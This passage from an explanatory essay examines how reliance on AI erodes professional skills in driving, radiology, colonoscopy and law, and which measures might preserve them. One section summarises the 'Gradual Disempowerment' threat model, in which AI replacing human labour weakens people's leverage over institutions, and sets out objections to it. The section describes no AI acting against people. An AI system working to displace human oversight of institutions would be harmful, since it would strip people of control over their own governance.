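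An independent IIHS study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and reports 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The comparison is difficult because companies and ordinary drivers report different crashes. Companies had to report even minor scrapes, while about half of all human crashes go unreported. The IIHS researchers therefore counted only robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This required judgment, and excluding too many crashes would make Waymo look safer than it is. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 136 crashes to create the whole difference. People also often fail to report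 crashes they should, so the human rate is probably too low, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven relatively little there. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller gap in San Francisco.

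Streetsblog's headline also calls human drivers a "way too low" bar. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a robotaxi could beat it without being safer than a sober, attentive driver. The average is still a fair standard for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, if they replace a typical mix of drivers, but it is less useful to a careful driver deciding whether to give up driving.

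Waymo's more recent figures are even better. EVwire reports that by March 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the difference at 45 crashes, which implies about three crashes instead of 48.

These results may not hold for other companies' robotaxis, whose crash rates nobody can calculate because the companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Crash rates also leave out other kinds of harm, such as when a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The results also don't support letting drivers of Level 2 cars lose their skills.

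### When is it safe to let a skill go?

The case for letting a skill disappear holds only if the AI is available when people need it and handles the cases that matter most better than people do. People must also be able to find its errors without the old skill, and to rebuild the skill if they turn out to need it.

An AI can be better on average and still miss cases that a person would catch. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the example of an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. Radiologists would still find some of the 5% it missed. If their misses were unrelated to the AI's, the two together would miss only one nodule in 200, compared with one in 20 for the AI alone. If radiologists missed everything the AI missed, the two together would still miss one in 20. To decide whether it still needs radiologists' skill at finding nodules,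 a hospital therefore has to know how many of the AI's misses they catch in practice and how often they wrongly overrule it, as well as the two detection rates.

People without the old skill can still find some errors by waiting to see what happens. A screening programme can count interval cancers even if none of its radiologists reads better than the AI. But this takes about two years, and the wide confidence interval in the MASAI trial shows that detecting a modest decline would require a very large number of women. Other errors may never come to light. If an AI drafts a weak legal argument and the client loses, the client may conclude that the case was weak.

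Rebuilding a skill takes time and usually someone to teach it. The Finnish accountants were clearly recovering theirs within about two years. A skill that takes years to rebuild won't help during a week-long outage. Surgeons could relearn a rare open operation from older colleagues, but that gets much harder once the last of those colleagues retires.

### How often does the AI have to be on?

Suppose a clinic uses AI in a share u of cases. Call the result with AI A, the original result without it H, and the weakened result without it, after people have lost some skill, H′. Adopting the AI raises the average result when

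uA + (1 − u)H′ > H

If A is greater than H′, this is the same as

u > (H − H′) / (A − H′)

In the Polish colonoscopy study, the adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (H) to 22.4% (H′). If AI adds 8.1 percentage points to the original rate, as in the pooled trials, the rate with AI (A) is 36.5%. AI then has to be used in more than 43% of colonoscopies (6.0/14.1) for the overall detection rate to exceed the original 28.4%. Other assumptions give very different thresholds.

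| Assumption | A | H′ | AI must be on for more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled gain of 8.1 points, added to the original rate | 36.5% | 22.4% | 43% of cases |
| Gain of about 5 points, as in the American veterans' hospitals | 33.4% | 22.4% | 55% |
| Pooled gain of 8.1 points, added to the weakened rate | 30.5% | 22.4% | 74% |
| The Polish study's own rate with AI | 25.3% | 22.4% | No share is enough |
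| Pooled gain and no loss of skill | 36.5% | 28.4% | Any share is enough |

The third row would be right if using AI on other days had weakened the skills of the doctors in the trials' control groups. The fourth row assumes that AI caused the whole decline in Poland, which is unlikely. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, they used it in 53% of colonoscopies. That share is enough in the first row but not in the second or third.

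The size of the skill loss is also uncertain. The confidence interval for the Polish decline ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the threshold in the first row could be anywhere between 16% and 56%.

With the figures in the first row and the AI on for 95% of cases, a clinic's overall detection rate would be 35.8%, well above the original 28.4%. But a patient who comes in on a day without AI would have a 22.4% chance that the doctor finds an adenoma, instead of 28.4%. This loss could also grow with u, because doctors who hardly ever work without AI may lose more skill than the Polish doctors did.

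The calculation also counts every adenoma equally. In one of the trials Sánchez describes, the extra adenomas found with the software were mostly smaller than a centimetre. If doctors started missing larger ones when working without AI, a clinic could find more adenomas overall and still prevent fewer cancers.

### Where would new knowledge come from?

Doctors who lose a skill may contribute less to medical knowledge, even if their clinic's results improve. Experts produce much of the knowledge that other people and AI learn from. For example, document-review software will rank documents badly if lawyers mislabel the examples it learns from.

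*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) turns this worry into a mathematical model. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. People who put effort into a case gain some of both, and the general knowledge they gain becomes available to everyone. But they benefit only from their own decision, so they ignore the benefit of their effort to others.

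The AI in the basic model gives advice about the case and adds nothing to general knowledge. As its advice gets better, people have less reason to make an effort of their own. General knowledge meanwhile goes out of date as the world changes:

new X = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + c))

X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, c is what everyone's effort adds to it in one period, and Σ² is how much the world changes. With an invented value of 0.1 for Σ², X settles at 5 if c stays at 5, and at 2 if c stays at 0.5. In this example, a 90% cut in effort lowers the precision of general knowledge by 60% but does not eliminate it.

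The danger is that c does not stay constant. People with less general knowledge get less out of studying a case, so they cut their effort further. How much they cut depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which measures how strongly effort responds to a change in its reward. If ε is 4, a 1% lower reward leads to about 4% less effort.

Four is also the value of ε above which general knowledge can disappear. When X is close to zero, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to X², but people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, their effort shrinks faster than the effort required, and general knowledge disappears. A community can avoid this only if it starts with enough knowledge and the AI's accuracy stays below a threshold. If ε is below 4, better AI still reduces general knowledge, but the community keeps some. In both cases, improving the AI's accuracy beyond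 a certain level makes people worse off in the long run.

Nobody knows whether the real elasticity is anywhere near 4. This is Kallel and El Louadi's central objection, and they expect effort to respond less in professions with licences, liability and reputations to protect. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves give medical training standards as an example of what makes effort less elastic. Such standards make a full collapse of medical knowledge less likely, but requiring doctors to train for a certain number of years doesn't ensure that they work through the cases themselves.

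The other weak point is the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists, and similar contributions in mathematics and weather forecasting. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include this possibility, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but people's contributions can still shrink. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, says that public knowledge would still erode unless AI's contribution were very strong. In some sciences, AI's contribution may already be approaching that level. It is harder to see how AI alone would discover that a new drug causes a rash if no doctor examined the patients and recorded the rash.

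Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that every generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. Real professions have older members who pass on what they know, which could make knowledge more stable. But this depends on younger people still working alongside them, which AI may also reduce.

The best-known evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be reasoning just as much in private chats, where researchers can't see it. But whether the results become public still matters for general knowledge.

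One remedy in the model is to limit AI's accuracy on purpose. This is unlikely to happen, because no company wants to make its product worse, and a hospital could hardly defend giving today's patients worse advice for the sake of future knowledge. Wider sharing of what people learn avoids both problems, and in the model it raises welfare at any level of AI accuracy.

### Institutions that no longer need people

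Suppose AI did every task well and produced all the knowledge it needed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could still lose control over the institutions that govern their lives. People influence these institutions directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because economies and governments depend on their work, taxes and cooperation. For example, a health service has to negotiate with striking doctors because it can't treat patients without them. If AI can supply what people now supply, this indirect influence weakens.

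Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments have less reason to listen to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. The effects could also spread between institutions. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying for laws that make replacing them easier. If the state supports people who have lost their income, they become more dependent on a state that has less need of them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction, without any AI trying to seize power.

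The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway became a major oil producer and remained a democracy, although its citizens still pay substantial taxes. Strong institutions may survive a loss of economic leverage, at least if they existed beforehand.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this argument only makes things worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, strike or vote for restrictions, and the argument allows little chance that they will succeed. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to defeat it, because firms and countries that keep people in charge would lose to those that don't. That may be true of a trading firm, but it is less obviously true of a court, which doesn't compete for cases in the same way. Jedlička's alternative is only partly reassuring, because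 it includes serious social conflict over AI before the technology has replaced most people.

The argument is about AI replacing people throughout society, so it gives little reason to worry about a clinic buying colonoscopy software. It matters more for skills that give people the power to refuse. A judge who can no longer decide a case without AI may still have the legal right to reject an AI's draft ruling, but has little basis for doing so.

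## Which measures keep skills alive, and how well do they work?

Researchers have not yet shown that any measure preserves professionals' skills over years of working with AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now." Hospitals, airlines and law firms have many ideas, some of which have done well in trials, but nearly all of those trials measured how people performed with the AI still on.

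| Measure | Evidence that it protects skills against AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI-off practice | Untested, though two colonoscopy studies give hints | Worse results for patients treated without the AI |
| Answering before the AI does | Tested only on assisted accuracy | Time, and good advice that people then ignore |
| Showing the AI's reasons | Tested only on assisted accuracy | Reading time |
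| Nudges | Tested only on assisted accuracy | Running extra AI models |
| Planted test cases | Untested | Extra cases to read |
| Simulation and retesting | Untested | Staff time and equipment |
| Teaching methods | One tested on school pupils' unassisted skill, untested in doctors and lawyers | Teachers' time |

### Working without the AI on purpose

AI-off practice means scheduling some work without the AI to keep a skill in use. Aviation has long experience with a similar practice. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), saw in flight data that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, for instance when their workload was low.

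The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) gave more specific advice. It said airlines should encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and let the captain decide when conditions are suitable. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA evidently did not know how much practice is enough, and neither notice cites a trial comparing pilots who flew by hand more often with those who did so less.

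RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a 2024 safety advisory for the Americas, cites a survey by the airline association IATA in which a significant number of pilots reported that their manual handling had got worse. This could mean that occasional hand-flying doesn't preserve the skill, or that pilots rarely do it.

Pilots may also be practising the wrong skill by concentrating on manual flying. The FAA has cited Casner and colleagues' conclusion that thinking skills erode quickly without practice. A hospital that copied the airlines might therefore do better to have doctors work out diagnoses without AI than to concentrate on manual technique. Doctors could not practise everything, and Eric Poon of Duke Health, quoted by Tanner, says part of his job is to ask which skills clinicians need to retain.

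In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), the European Society for Organ Transplantation recommends periodic practice without AI. It cites only one source for this recommendation, a paper about using AI to teach ultrasound to kidney specialists. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills.

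The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to do a task on their own before using an AI tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. This should help prevent never-skilling, but someone who meets the requirement on the first day can still lose the skill later.

Two of the colonoscopy studies were unplanned tests of frequent work without AI, since doctors in both did about half their colonoscopies without it. Unassisted detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. If AI did cause the Polish decline, a few days a month without it would probably not have prevented the decline. If the doctors were making less effort, seeing their unassisted results might have helped them more than extra practice.

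### What AI-off days cost patients

Suppose a clinic does 2,000 colonoscopies a year and switches its software off one day in ten, which affects 200 patients. At the Polish clinics' detection rates after they introduced AI (25.3% with the software on and 22.4% with it off), the clinic's doctors would find an adenoma in this many patients:

with AI: 200 × 25.3% = 50.6

without AI: 200 × 22.4% = 44.8

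About six patients a year would go home with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with AI. This estimate is based on the Polish gap, which was small enough to be due to chance. If AI instead raised detection by about 8 percentage points, as in the pooled trials, the clinic would miss adenomas in about 16 patients a year.

Working without AI might help the other 1,800 patients if it makes doctors better at finding what the software overlooks. Raising their detection rate by about a third of a percentage point would make up for the six missed patients. But a trial would need more than 250,000 colonoscopies in each group to detect an improvement that small, so the clinic could never tell from its own results whether its AI-off days were worthwhile.

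In law, the main drawback of having juniors draft without AI is the extra time. The students in Choi and colleagues' trial drafted a contract in 32% less time with GPT-4, so a firm should expect a junior to take nearly 50% longer without it. The client need not get a worse contract, because a senior lawyer can compare the junior's draft with the AI's before sending anything.

### Answering before the AI does

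A radiologist can record their own reading of a scan before the software shows its result. This gives them unassisted practice on every case, and patients still benefit from the AI. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, Temple University psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus recommends this approach for everyone.

The drawback is that people who have committed to an answer may ignore good advice, as doctors often did in the experiments that Cabitza and colleagues pooled. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, whose study of explanations is described below, cite other research on diagnostic software. It found that suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made very little difference afterwards.

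Edström and colleagues report a similar result in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*. Twenty operators scanned the same five patients and advised on whether each needed a biopsy. Their advice was right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's assessment and 69.2% afterwards, though five patients are too few to support a general conclusion. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who had done the scan, so a doctor who loses the skill of taking a good ultrasound image may also make the AI's assessments less accurate.

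Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't stop people deferring to it either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising their readings of mammograms after seeing the AI's. Some changed the grade because they noticed something they had overlooked, and a similar number because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

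No study covered here followed doctors who spent months giving their own answer before seeing the AI's, and then tested them without AI. But this way of working could supply the missing data. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Over several years, the first decisions would show whether unassisted performance was declining. They might understate how well doctors can do unassisted, since a doctor who knows the AI's answer is coming may not try as hard. Answering first also takes time, and an extra 30 seconds on each of 60 scans a day adds up to half an hour.

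### Do reasons and warnings help?

An AI that shows its reasoning should be easier to correct. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, with any errors left in, and each group got a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

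The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy. The researchers think the reasons helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their data on how often radiologists followed the advice provide little support for this.

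| What GPT-4 showed | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses (share choosing the first) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice just as often when it came with step-by-step reasons as when it came with hardly any. The step-by-step reasons may have helped simply because the advice that came with them was better. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when the researchers told it to explain its steps, and in 75% when they only asked for a diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured the step-by-step reasons. Another analysis, limited to cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, found no significant effect, but it left out the cases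 where AI help may have mattered most.

The list of five had the most worrying result. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it. The trial tested the radiologists only once and never withdrew the advice, so it can't show how any of the formats affects unassisted skill.

Explanations can also make doctors trust an AI too readily. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* describes a study of 220 physicians. They tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly when it highlighted the relevant part of the image, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Explanations that make doctors compare alternatives may work better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes one experiment in which the AI showed evidence for and against a diagnosis and another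 in which it showed similar past cases. Accuracy improved in both experiments, but they had only 10 and 16 participants.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) followed up the team's earlier trial of planted errors by testing nudges as a remedy. Nudges steer people's attention without restricting what they can do. The researchers randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who could all consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also learned how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test, and saw a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other kinds of LLM.

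The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain, given that planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by about 12 points in the team's earlier trial. The nudge also takes few resources, since it only requires querying three more models about each case.

But the traffic light gave the physicians a second opinion from other AI models as well as directing their attention, and that opinion would help less with mistakes that all the models make. Physicians might also learn to think hard only when the light is red. The trial measured their reasoning with ChatGPT's advice available, so the traffic light could improve their decisions with AI while their unassisted skill continues to decline.

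### Planted errors, simulators and retests

Airports use planted tests to keep baggage screeners alert. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often than they otherwise would. A hospital could do the same by adding archived scans with wrong AI results to a radiologist's normal workload.

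Planting errors in an AI's output would make it much easier to measure what share of its mistakes a supervisor catches. If a radiologist reads 10,000 cases a year and one in 50 is a test, the 200 tests would be enough to estimate that share to within about 7 percentage points. At a minute each, they would take just over three hours a year. The hospital would have to keep planted results out of real patients' records. A law firm could also plant a real case with a false summary in an AI draft, but it would need a reliable way to remove the error before filing.

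Tests should include things people aren't looking for, because a test with only expected targets would not reveal whether people miss unexpected ones. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it.

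Simulators let people practise without the AI at no risk to anyone. In the AAMC article, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, points out that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months. Such tests probably do little for skills they leave out. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study struggled to navigate unaided, and the co-pilots of Air France flight 447 had never practised a stall at high altitude.

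LLMs could make simulation cheaper in medicine by writing realistic cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used such cases to study how radiology residents respond to AI, and argues that hospitals could test how their own staff work with a tool before using it on patients. But the residents read descriptions of scans, not the scans, so this method can't test whether a doctor can still see a tumour.

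Hospitals could instead retest radiologists on archived scans with known outcomes. Reading sixty scans a year, half of them with cancer, would take each radiologist about an hour. That is too few scans to judge one person, because a radiologist who finds 24 of the 30 cancers (80%) could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 63% to 90%. Twenty radiologists would produce 600 readings of scans with cancer, probably enough to show whether the department's overall detection rate had fallen from 80% to 70%.

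### Teaching people to supervise AI

The AAMC article describes several medical schools that have started teaching students to work with AI without relying on it. The University of Missouri has reworked its curriculum, and students might have to identify which parts of an AI's output are accurate and which are made up. At George Washington University, Rohini Ganjoo sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. Youngjin Cho at the University of Georgia has written guidance under which students think first, then check with AI, and then reflect on whether it helped them learn.

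These methods are sensible, but the article reports no test of whether students taught this way reason better without AI. The closest evidence is a school trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which a chatbot that gave only hints did little harm to pupils' unassisted work but did not improve it. Teaching students to find errors in AI output may also work only if they already know enough medicine to recognise the errors.

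Banner Health, an American hospital group, controls which AI tools trainees use by examining each one first, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

Law firms are considering more coaching. *Legal talent 2.0* (2026), by the international law firm Simmons & Simmons, proposes that juniors train more like surgeons, through supervised work on difficult matters, with senior lawyers explaining each decision. The firm offers no data on how well this works. Coaching could train juniors better than document review does, because they get feedback, but it takes time from the firm's most expensive lawyers. If a partner who bills $800 an hour spends two hours a week coaching one junior for 46 weeks, the firm gives up $73,600 in fees.

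### What do professional bodies require?

Aviation has the clearest rules on maintaining skills without automation. By 2017, the FAA had added several manual exercises to the training it requires of airlines, including flying without reliable airspeed readings and recovering from a stall. Hand-flying on ordinary flights is still only recommended. EASA (2013), the European regulator, gave similar advice and said it was not mandatory.

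Medical bodies have mostly issued principles. In a framework published in August 2026, the AMA insisted that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in their keeping that role. The European transplant society wants professionals to understand what their AI tools can and can't do, but its paper is also guidance. Even a binding rule that a doctor must supervise the AI, such as Europe's postponed oversight duties, would not by itself ensure that the doctor can still do the work without the AI.

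Lawyers must check what AI produces, but none of the rules described earlier requires them to show that they can research or draft without it. Ordinary drivers have even fewer obligations. Their cars may monitor whether they are watching the road, but an owner who has let the car steer for ten years doesn't have to show that they can still drive.

### Who has a reason to pay?

Airlines pay for simulator tests because their pilots can't fly without passing them, and their competitors have to pay too. If a hospital decides on its own to have doctors work without AI on some days, they will work more slowly and miss more adenomas on those days. The benefit may come years later, when the software fails or a doctor catches an unusual error, and by then the doctor may work somewhere else. Law firms have the same problem with juniors who leave once they are trained.

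Simmons & Simmons acknowledges that firms won't recover the full cost of training through client work, and suggests treating some of it as an investment, like research and development. Clients will benefit from having experienced lawyers in ten years, but each would prefer that another firm's clients pay to train them.

Insurers that cover negligence claims have a reason to pay for retesting skills, since they lose money when a doctor or lawyer misses an AI's mistake. They could charge less to hospitals and law firms that retest their staff. But to set the discount, they would need to know how much retesting reduces claims, and nobody has measured that.

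AI companies could build the tests into their products at little extra cost. Wachter suggests tools that periodically test or coach the user instead of only giving answers. Companies have mixed incentives to offer this, because hospitals might value a tool that helps their doctors keep their skills, but customers who can't work without a product are less likely to cancel it.

Retesting drivers would be the hardest to fund. Testing Britain's roughly 40 million licence holders every ten years would mean 4 million tests a year. At an hour each, they would require about 2,500 full-time examiners. Other road users would gain from any improvement in safety, but drivers would have to give up time, and probably money, and could lose their licences.
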